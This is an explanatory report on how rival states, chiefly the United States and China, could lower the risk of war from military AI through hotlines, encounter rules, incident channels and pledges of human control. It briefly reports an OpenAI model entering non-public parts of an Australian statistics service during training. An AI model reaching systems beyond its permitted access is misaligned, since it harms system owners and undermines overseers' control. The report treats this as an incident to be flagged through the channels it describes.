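Rules for encounters mainly lower p, the chance that an encounter becomes an incident. Hotlines lower q, the chance that an incident becomes fighting. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments both accepted that war might come, but they wanted it to start only through a deliberate decision, as CNAS explains. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, which carried written messages.

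President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty during a war with Egypt and other Arab states. American carriers launched aircraft to help the ship, and Soviet warships nearby could have mistaken this for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Moscow where the aircraft were going and why.

A message helps only if the other side has some reason to believe it. Suppose a government loses a patrol boat and thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival sank it on purpose. If the rival calls to say the sinking was an accident, the estimate stays at 40%, because a guilty rival would make the same call. But suppose the two sides have agreed to hand over their radar tracks and pull back their other boats after any incident. If an innocent rival would do this 90% of the time and a guilty one only 20%, complying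 lowers the estimate to 13%. Refusing raises it to 84%, so the agreement also makes silence more alarming than it was before.

Rivals can keep such agreements without trusting each other, because each can retaliate if the other stops. In another invented example, harassing foreign warships is worth 2 a year to a navy, since it learns how their crews react, and being harassed costs 3. If both navies harass, each loses 1 a year, and if neither does, each gets 0. A navy that breaks the rules gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, because its rival now breaks them too. If r is the chance each year that the two navies will still be at peace a year later, breaking the rules is worth:

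**2 − r ÷ (1 − r)**

This is negative if r is above two thirds, so a navy that expects a long peace will follow the rules out of self-interest. If both sides expect war within months, r falls, which weakens their incentive to follow the rules in the kind of crisis the rules are meant for.

### The main types

A hotline can help end fighting only if leaders can stop their own forces. They may not be able to stop AI weapons, because one reason to make a drone autonomous is so that it can operate without a radio link. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because word of the peace treaty had not reached them. Two presidents could agree on a ceasefire by telephone while an underwater drone that couldn't receive the order continued its mission.

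States give rivals advance notice of missile tests and large exercises so that the rivals' officers do not mistake them for attacks. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. The notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway informed Russia before launching a research rocket, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, and the alert they raised reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. For AI weapons, a navy could announce that it will test a swarm of drone boats in a certain area for three days.

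Rules for encounters set out how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet ships may not aim guns at each other, carry out mock attacks or shine searchlights at each other's bridges. In 2014, Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which contains similar but voluntary rules and a list of standard signals.

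Marking means using lights, painted signs or radio broadcasts to identify a craft as uncrewed. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that officers react more mildly to drones than to crews, so a captain who can see that a craft is uncrewed may be less inclined to overreact to it. But a mark would also show a rival which craft it can shoot at with little fear of retaliation. A mark could therefore lower q and raise p.

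Exchanges of doctrine and testing practice are meant to reduce the fear that a rival is rushing untested weapons into service. A state can describe how it tests its systems and which officials must approve them without revealing the test results. CNAS suggests that governments also share civilian research on AI safety. It warns that grand statements of principle can backfire if a state's conduct plainly contradicts them.

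In a joint inquiry, officers from both sides compare their records after an incident. In August 1964, bad weather and false radar returns in the Gulf of Tonkin convinced American officers that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them for the second time in three days. The second attack apparently never happened, but the United States bombed North Vietnam the next day. A joint inquiry could have exposed the mistake only if President Johnson had been willing to wait for it.

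### Proposals for craft without a crew

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would adapt the 1972 naval agreement to autonomous systems. States would agree on rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft, and could also mark each craft to show its degree of autonomy and keep some areas free of autonomous systems. These measures are meant to prevent accidents and reduce doubt about intentions. If both sides know how a drone boat should behave when another vessel approaches, they can more easily tell whether a deviation was a malfunction or was ordered.

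Writing such rules is harder than it was in 1972. A human captain can obey an instruction to keep well clear, but a programmer will usually have to turn it into a distance and a speed. If a navy publishes that its boats always turn away at 200 metres, a rival can use that to herd them, so the navy may prefer to leave some doubt about what its boats will do.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, applies the idea to American and Chinese uncrewed craft in the western Pacific. Shugart expects a collision or shoot-down there to be unusually dangerous because the two countries would probably disagree about whether it happened in Chinese or international waters. Both forces also have reason to strike first, since a surprise missile salvo could decide a naval battle within minutes. If q is this high, preventing an incident there is worth more than preventing one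 elsewhere.

The plan builds on CUES and on the safety rules that the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 2014, and it has three steps:

- The United States would adopt rules for its own uncrewed craft, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines.
- It would then negotiate minimal changes to the existing rules with China.
- Finally, the two countries would agree on radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft, promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors, and ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft.

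Either side could suspend any of the rules at any time, except the one on nuclear weapons. This makes the plan easier to sign, but both governments could drop most of it when a crisis starts. Shugart accepts that they might, and argues that the rules would help mostly in ordinary times, when they could prevent the incident that starts a crisis.

Shugart recommends rules about visible behaviour because rivals can check it. The crew of a passing ship can see where a drone boat is, how it moves, what lights it shows and sometimes whether it carries weapons, but not whether a person is steering or what the boat will do if someone fires at it. This counts against the proposal to mark a craft's degree of autonomy, since rivals would have only the owner's word that the mark was accurate.

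Suppose that two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol boat to a disputed reef, and the boats meet head-on at night.

| Moment | No agreed rules | Agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | One boat turns right, as merchant ships do. The other has orders to block it, and they collide. | Both boats turn right. They collide only if one has a fault. |
| First minutes | Each navy sees that its boat has gone silent. Jamming or an attack would look the same. | Each boat has been broadcasting its course and the fact that it is uncrewed. |
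| First hour | Both navies send warships to recover the wrecks and protect their secrets. | Duty officers talk on an agreed line and decide who will approach first. |
| First day | Each government publishes its own video and blames the other. | The navies exchange radar tracks and pull back their other boats. |

The rules on steering lower p, and the measures that apply after the collision lower q. The first hour after the collision is probably the most dangerous, because that is when people arrive. Losing a machine may provoke only a protest, but two warships racing for the same wreck put hundreds of sailors at risk.

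In December 2016, a Chinese warship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines. The crew of the American survey ship that had launched it demanded it back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed away with it. The two governments talked, and China returned the drone five days after taking it. The governments had no special rules for uncrewed craft, so such an incident can end peacefully without them, at least when neither government wants a fight.

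### The American and Soviet navies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of any measure of this kind. According to commonly cited US Navy figures, the US and Soviet navies had more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. By 1982–83 there were about 40. Shugart concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them.

If the number of encounters stayed the same, a fall from 100 to 40 means p fell by 60%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that would cut the expected number of wars from 0.06 a year to 0.03. The number of encounters is unknown, but it may well have risen because the Soviet fleet was sailing further from home. In that case, p fell by more than 60%.

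There is fairly good evidence that the agreement had an effect of its own, apart from the improvement in relations at the time. President Nixon signed the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles during the same week of May 1972, also in Moscow, and friendlier governments might have told their captains to behave better anyway. But relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the low figure comes from 1982–83, one of the worst periods of the Cold War. The two navies also kept holding their regular meetings. However, this is only one case, and Soviet captains may simply have become more experienced.

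In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The American ships were exercising a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, so the dispute was about where they could go, not how they should steer. No fighting followed, and the next year the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the law. China and the United States have a similar dispute over the South China Sea, which rules about ships' lights and the distances between them will not settle.

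A navy using crewless boats may also have less reason to act with restraint than those Soviet captains did. The captains could drown if they rammed another ship, while the navy would lose only a drone, so harassment carries less risk. In March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the incident.

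### Europe and the Himalayas

The Vienna Document is the most detailed agreement on advance notice. Its 57 participating states in Europe, North America and Central Asia promise to announce military exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead, and to invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced an exercise with 12,700 troops. Some NATO governments thought the true number was several times higher, but they had little means of proving it without observers. The document also allows exercises at short notice, which Russia held often.

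In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded two weeks later. The document had no chance of preventing a deliberate attack, but Russia's silence should have made one look more likely, because a government not planning an attack would have had good reason to explain itself.

India and China had several agreements on their disputed border, including limits on the use of firearms near it. In June 2020 their troops fought there anyway, mostly with fists, clubs and stones, and at least 24 soldiers died. CNAS thinks the agreements probably kept the number of deaths down. In the formula's terms, the agreements failed to lower p but may have lowered c, the harm of the fighting. Shugart adds that cooperation has broken down since then, because each violation gave the other side less reason to keep the remaining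 rules.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a defence hotline since 2008 and a forum for talks on safety at sea since 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the island of Hainan. For about half a day the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Pentagon said in 2023 that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior defence officials since 2021.

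Shugart attributes the refusals to the two governments' different views of such contacts. American officials want to use them most when relations are worst, while China seems to treat them as a reward for good behaviour, which it withdraws when the United States does something it dislikes. China also tends to regard trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western governments hope that cooperation will produce trust. Beijing may also want to leave doubt about whether it will answer a hotline, because a foreign navy that knows it can resolve an accident by talking might sail closer to the Chinese coast.

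The 2014 rules have worked little better. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of an American one in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. After President Biden met President Xi that November, the two militaries resumed talks, and American officials said that dangerous intercepts had become much rarer. The rules were in force throughout, so they cannot explain the rise or the fall. Chinese conduct followed the state of relations between the two countries, which Soviet conduct in the early 1980s did not.

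One explanation is that the Soviet Union had a navy on every ocean and feared accidents as much as the Americans did. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast and wants them to leave, so a little danger helps it by discouraging them from operating there. Its interests may change as its navy and drones operate farther from China.

### Declarations and summits

In February 2023, the United States launched its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI throughout its service life and train people to understand its limits. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A navy that did all this would have fewer accidents, which would lower p. But neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration, so it does not cover both sides of the most dangerous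 rivalries. Many of the states that did endorse it already had similar policies.

In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Spain hosted the third in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

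These summits have helped officials from smaller countries learn about the subject, and a later agreement may use some of their vocabulary. They have become weaker as measures against war because the two strongest military powers have left. CNAS raised the possibility in 2021 that a broad code of conduct would divert effort from more specific agreements instead of leading to them. In three years the summits have produced no hotline and no rules for encounters, which is consistent with that possibility but does not prove it.

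### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lasted a day and ended without a joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. No second round followed under President Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold new talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

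On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. This probably made agreement easier, since the two governments disagree most about those controls. Within a week, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

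The channel is for serious incidents with AI models, including those that don't involve weapons. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a training exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model had entered a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick warning with enough technical detail to check could have lowered q. But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and the Australian government did not hear about the intrusion until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). Civilian rules that make companies report incidents quickly would therefore make this channel more useful.

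The US and China would probably handle a collision between two drone boats through their armed forces instead. The two governments also agreed at the Washington summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed further channels for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

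Economic officials have so far led the US-China AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place within the trade negotiations. This gives the talks regular meetings and senior attention, but it also makes them vulnerable to tariff disputes, and a treasury official may not know whom to contact about an incident involving a drone.

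Much of the channel has been agreed but not yet put into practice. Neither the US nor China has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next session of the dialogue was due that month, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

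Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreement should be judged by whether it makes the rivals less opaque to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation, not as arms control. It does not slow AI development in either country, change the balance between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. Lonergan thinks both governments have reason to reduce that risk, since they compete fiercely over AI but share a concern about its role in nuclear decisions. Lonergan finds some guidance in the Cold War, but notes that both the technology and the politics have changed.

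Lonergan describes a difference between China and the United States that could cause trouble early. China worries about what AI could do to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore regard an American chatbot that spreads banned political material as a serious incident, while Washington would call it free speech. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, a channel could fill up with complaints that one side considers illegitimate, or go unused when it is needed. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, that without common criteria one government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

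Unofficial experts could draft such criteria. Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and security since 2019, and their talks continued while official contacts were frozen. CNAS notes that such talks are low-risk because they commit no government to anything, which also limits what they can achieve. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the governments start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. A first definition might cover only an AI system that acts on another country's military or nuclear network without its operator's permission, with a warning due within 24 hours of discovery.

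Each side will also use the talks to learn about the other. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see that it would give Beijing the same insight into the United States, so both sides will be careful about what they reveal. A warning that a model has escaped its operators' control is also an admission of weakness, and a government may delay it for that reason alone.

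*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. A daily test of the new channel would cost almost nothing and would show, well before a crisis, whether anyone answers.

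## What is a promise to keep humans in military decisions worth?

A promise to keep humans in military decisions probably does little by itself to prevent war, and is more useful as a basis for detailed rules. The nuclear powers have made several such promises since 2022, without a way to check compliance. The firmest one between the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country is known to want to hand to a machine. It does not cover the warnings and recommendations given to the person who decides, and experiments show that people often accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

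### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warnings and advice behind a launch order as well as the order itself. The first version of the American declaration on military AI, in February 2023, repeated this wording, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which China did not endorse, restored it.

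China had a reason to hesitate, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) explains. The United States had already bound itself, so by accepting the same rule China might appear to be giving in to a request that required nothing new of the Americans. But on 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the sentence in their published accounts of the meeting.

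Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the Lima statement was not a formal agreement. It was also narrower than the 2022 promise, because it left out the word "informing". RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima statement covers, from the use of AI in nuclear command's warning and communication systems, which the statement doesn't cover.

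In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on those systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep any AI in the systems under human control and oversight, and to publish policies confirming this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers voted for it, and four of them, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against. The resolution was not binding, so supporting it would have created few legal obligations. They may have disliked the request to publish policies on systems they keep secret. The vote suggests that nuclear powers will more readily promise that a human will order any launch than let other states set rules for the software behind that order.

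### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 would be the first between the United States and China to apply human control to conventional military operations. The main evidence for it is a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, according to AsiaOne, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

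For decades, navies have used ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The first of these promises would apply to those guns, but the other two probably would not.

The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xiong edited for another Chinese site, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together on the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's view, not a joint decision, and it does not mention armed forces. The same report does record that the two sides agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. Xi's words add almost nothing to the Chinese account of the September summit in Washington, which Lonergan quotes as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control".

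Once before that year, American officials had claimed more than Chinese officials confirmed. After the Beijing summit in May, a White House fact sheet listed agreements on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes that Chinese statements did not confirm, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

Bessent may well be right that Xi agreed in person, and the Chinese account does not contradict the American one. But neither government has published an agreed text, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the understanding will work. Both sides accept a general principle of human control, but only the American side has said publicly that it applies to major military operations.

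The name used for the technology could also limit what a promise covers. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said in September that the United States and China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump uses it as a synonym, but many researchers reserve the word for AI far more capable than any human. Under their definition, a promise about super intelligence would not cover any targeting system now in service.

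### What the wording leaves open

Neither government has defined what counts as a major operation. Shooting down one patrol aircraft is a small action by military standards, but it could start a crisis. If the understanding does not cover such actions, it does not reduce p, the chance that an encounter becomes an incident, in the places where rival drones are most likely to meet.

It is also unclear how long the human has to stay involved. A president who approves an air campaign in the morning has taken part in the decision to begin it, even if software then chooses every target until midnight. A government could also program its missiles to fire automatically if an attack destroys its capital, then argue that a person made the decision years earlier by approving the program.

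Warning and planning software is the largest omission from the Lima statement. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). AI in conventional weapons also matters, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its assessment of nuclear risks. A conventional drone that hunts missile trucks could make a nuclear force vulnerable without anyone deciding anything about nuclear weapons.

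### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

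Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

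An example with invented numbers shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose an officer in a crisis thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack that night. The satellites always detect a real attack, and give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then raises the chance of an attack to 91%. But suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms are always that small. An alarm showing five missiles then raises the chance to only 9%. The officer can make this correction only by knowing something about American war plans, which satellites could not have detected.

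Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and the Soviet leadership decided whether to use nuclear weapons. If software had done his job, it might have passed the alarm upwards as genuine. The Lima statement would allow software in that role, because a human leader would still decide whether to fire.

| Text | Software takes over Petrov's job | A leader approves a launch within ten seconds | A drone boat sinks a patrol boat by itself |
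|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Probably ruled out | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed only if a person oversees the software | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Not covered |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Allowed | Allowed, since a human is involved | Depends on the meaning of "major" |

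Modern AI might do Petrov's job better than the computer of 1983. A language model could take into account that a first strike with only five missiles is unlikely, and it would not be tired or afraid. But nobody can test it on real nuclear attacks, and it might fail in a way its designers didn't foresee, as the satellites did. The safest arrangement is probably software that checks the sensors and an officer who is free to disbelieve it.

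### Do people overrule machines?

Keeping an officer in Petrov's position helps only if the officer is willing to disagree with the machine. Psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

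*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two more recent experiments, in which more than 550 people briefly saw images from a simulated drone mission. Participants decided whether each target was an enemy, heard a robot's opinion, and then made a final choice about whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

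Not everyone trusts machines too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some received advice, which could be wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system. Participants could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

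Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking a machine than having no course. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

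All these experiments are limited because nobody's life depended on the answer. Earlier research suggests that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, so a president facing a nuclear launch might be much more sceptical than a student using a simulator. The bias is probably more dangerous among lower-ranking officers who deal with dozens of routine alerts and have no reason to think the next one matters.

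During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Having soldiers involved in the decision did not save the aircraft. A similar mistake during a stand-off over disputed waters could bring down a rival's aircraft.

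An officer can satisfy a promise that a human must be involved without catching most of a system's mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks and 50 of the recommendations are mistakes. An officer who catches nine in ten of the mistakes lets five through, while one who accepts two thirds of them lets about 33 through.

The time allowed for human review also matters. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account and said that analysts examined targets independently. An officer can confirm what is on the screen in 20 seconds but has little time to look for other evidence.

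Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that approving or vetoing a strike at the end of the process comes too late to count as control. This seems right for most targeting, where the software has by then selected the evidence and narrowed the options. But the final approval can still matter if the person giving it has other information. Petrov was also near the end of an automated process, but he could compare the satellite data with ground radar. A useful pledge would therefore specify what the person must have, such as a second source of information and a minimum time to use it. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government set policy and technical standards for human involvement in every process connected with nuclear weapons.

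### Is a promise worth having if nobody can check it?

In an interview with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked whether such commitments might be "temporary and tactical" because the use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify (Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*). A government that had secretly automated its launch orders would still have good reason to sign the same promise as an honest one.

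Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is automating its launch orders. It expects a rival that is doing so to sign the promise 90% of the time, and one that isn't to sign 95% of the time. A signature would then lower its estimate only to 19%, while a refusal would raise it to 33%. If almost any government would sign a promise, a signature is therefore poor evidence about the signer, though a refusal may be informative.

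A promise can also create false comfort. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other, and the United States and China did the same in 1998. Nobody could verify either agreement, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. President Clinton still repeatedly told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. That may have been true, but it gave them little reason to fear a deliberate launch less. One practical benefit was that an American missile launched by accident would have been set to fall into the ocean. An unverifiable promise can reduce the risk of accidents if the state actually changes its equipment.

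Supporters can answer that pledges also bind a government at home. Suppose a general proposes software that would launch missiles if communications with the president failed. An official who opposes the plan can point out that the president has publicly promised to keep humans in such decisions. In the United States, the official could also cite a law. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. However, a later Congress could change the law, and a president could ignore it.

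A promise has more effect at home if an official is responsible for defending it. China has made the arms control department in its foreign ministry formally responsible for AI, AsiaOne reports, while in Washington several agencies share that responsibility. But Chinese diplomats do not command the missile force, so they may know little about what it is automating.

AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not give up launch decisions even without a promise, because using nuclear weapons will always be a matter of politics and war. If so, the Lima statement is credible because it commits leaders only to what they would do anyway, but for the same reason it changes very little. A promise about warning software would change more but be harder to believe, because each side could gain a few minutes by breaking it.

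The best argument for the existing pledges is that governments can build on them. In War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had called for such a commitment, describe the Lima statement as "a valuable first step" with much work still to do. Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending the statement to the other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes that China and the United States also discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis.

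The record so far supports this argument only in part. The commitment has spread from three allies to China and, if Bessent is right, from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But its wording has become weaker. In 2022 three governments promised human control over everything that informs a nuclear decision, while the American account in 2026 requires only that a human be "involved". Progress on the details has also been slow. Trump and Xi did not discuss AI in depth when they met in October 2025, and no follow-up talks had taken place by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS wanted experts from both sides to discuss AI in nuclear operations.

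### What a better promise could cover

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit, presents proposals by an American and a Chinese scholar. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might exceed its instructions, and the victim could struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

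These rules improve on the Lima statement because they cover an act that could cause a nuclear crisis before any leader considered a launch. They would still be hard to enforce, since the victim of a cyberattack would see much the same traces whether a person or a program had started it. A ban on attacking each other's nuclear command systems, whoever gives the order, would avoid the question of who started the attack. But it would require both militaries to give up an option they may want in a war.

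Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. American and Chinese experts have worked on a shared glossary in unofficial talks, but they had not finished it by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). American officials do not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that the United States, China and Russia do not agree on what human control means.

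Perry World House makes a broader case for starting with AI in nuclear systems. Traditional arms control has stalled, and the institute doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear rivals, but concern about AI has given governments a new reason to talk. It thinks the usual objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy is overstated, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Companies also publish some of their standards and testing practices, so negotiators could refer to these without revealing secret programmes.

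Nuclear war is so deadly that making it even slightly less likely could be worth more than greatly reducing the number of drone incidents. Conventional military AI is also a less promising place to begin. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI now plays a key role on the battlefield, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. A government that believes this will not readily limit its own planning software.

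The weakness of the nuclear approach is that the easiest part is already done. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) likewise sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. A promise covering the officers who assess warnings of an attack would be more valuable.

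If the United States and China added "informing" to the Lima statement, the United States would only be repeating the wording of its 2022 promise. China, which is building its own missile-warning satellites, would be promising for the first time to keep a person in Petrov's position. Outsiders would still need some technical way to check that the person was there, but officers on both sides would at least know that their governments expected them to question the machine's output.

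## Which limits on AI weapons could rival states agree on?

The limits on AI weapons that rival states could most easily agree on would mostly do little to prevent war between them. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, mainly to protect civilians, and in November 2026 they decided to draft a text by 2028 without settling whether it will be binding. Limits on weapons that threaten nuclear forces or their command networks would do more to reduce interstate risk, but they would require armed forces to give up more, and no formal negotiations on them are under way.

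### When have limits held?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts to limit weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. States want a limit if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, if states can see whether others obey it, if governments control their own forces, and if few countries have to agree.

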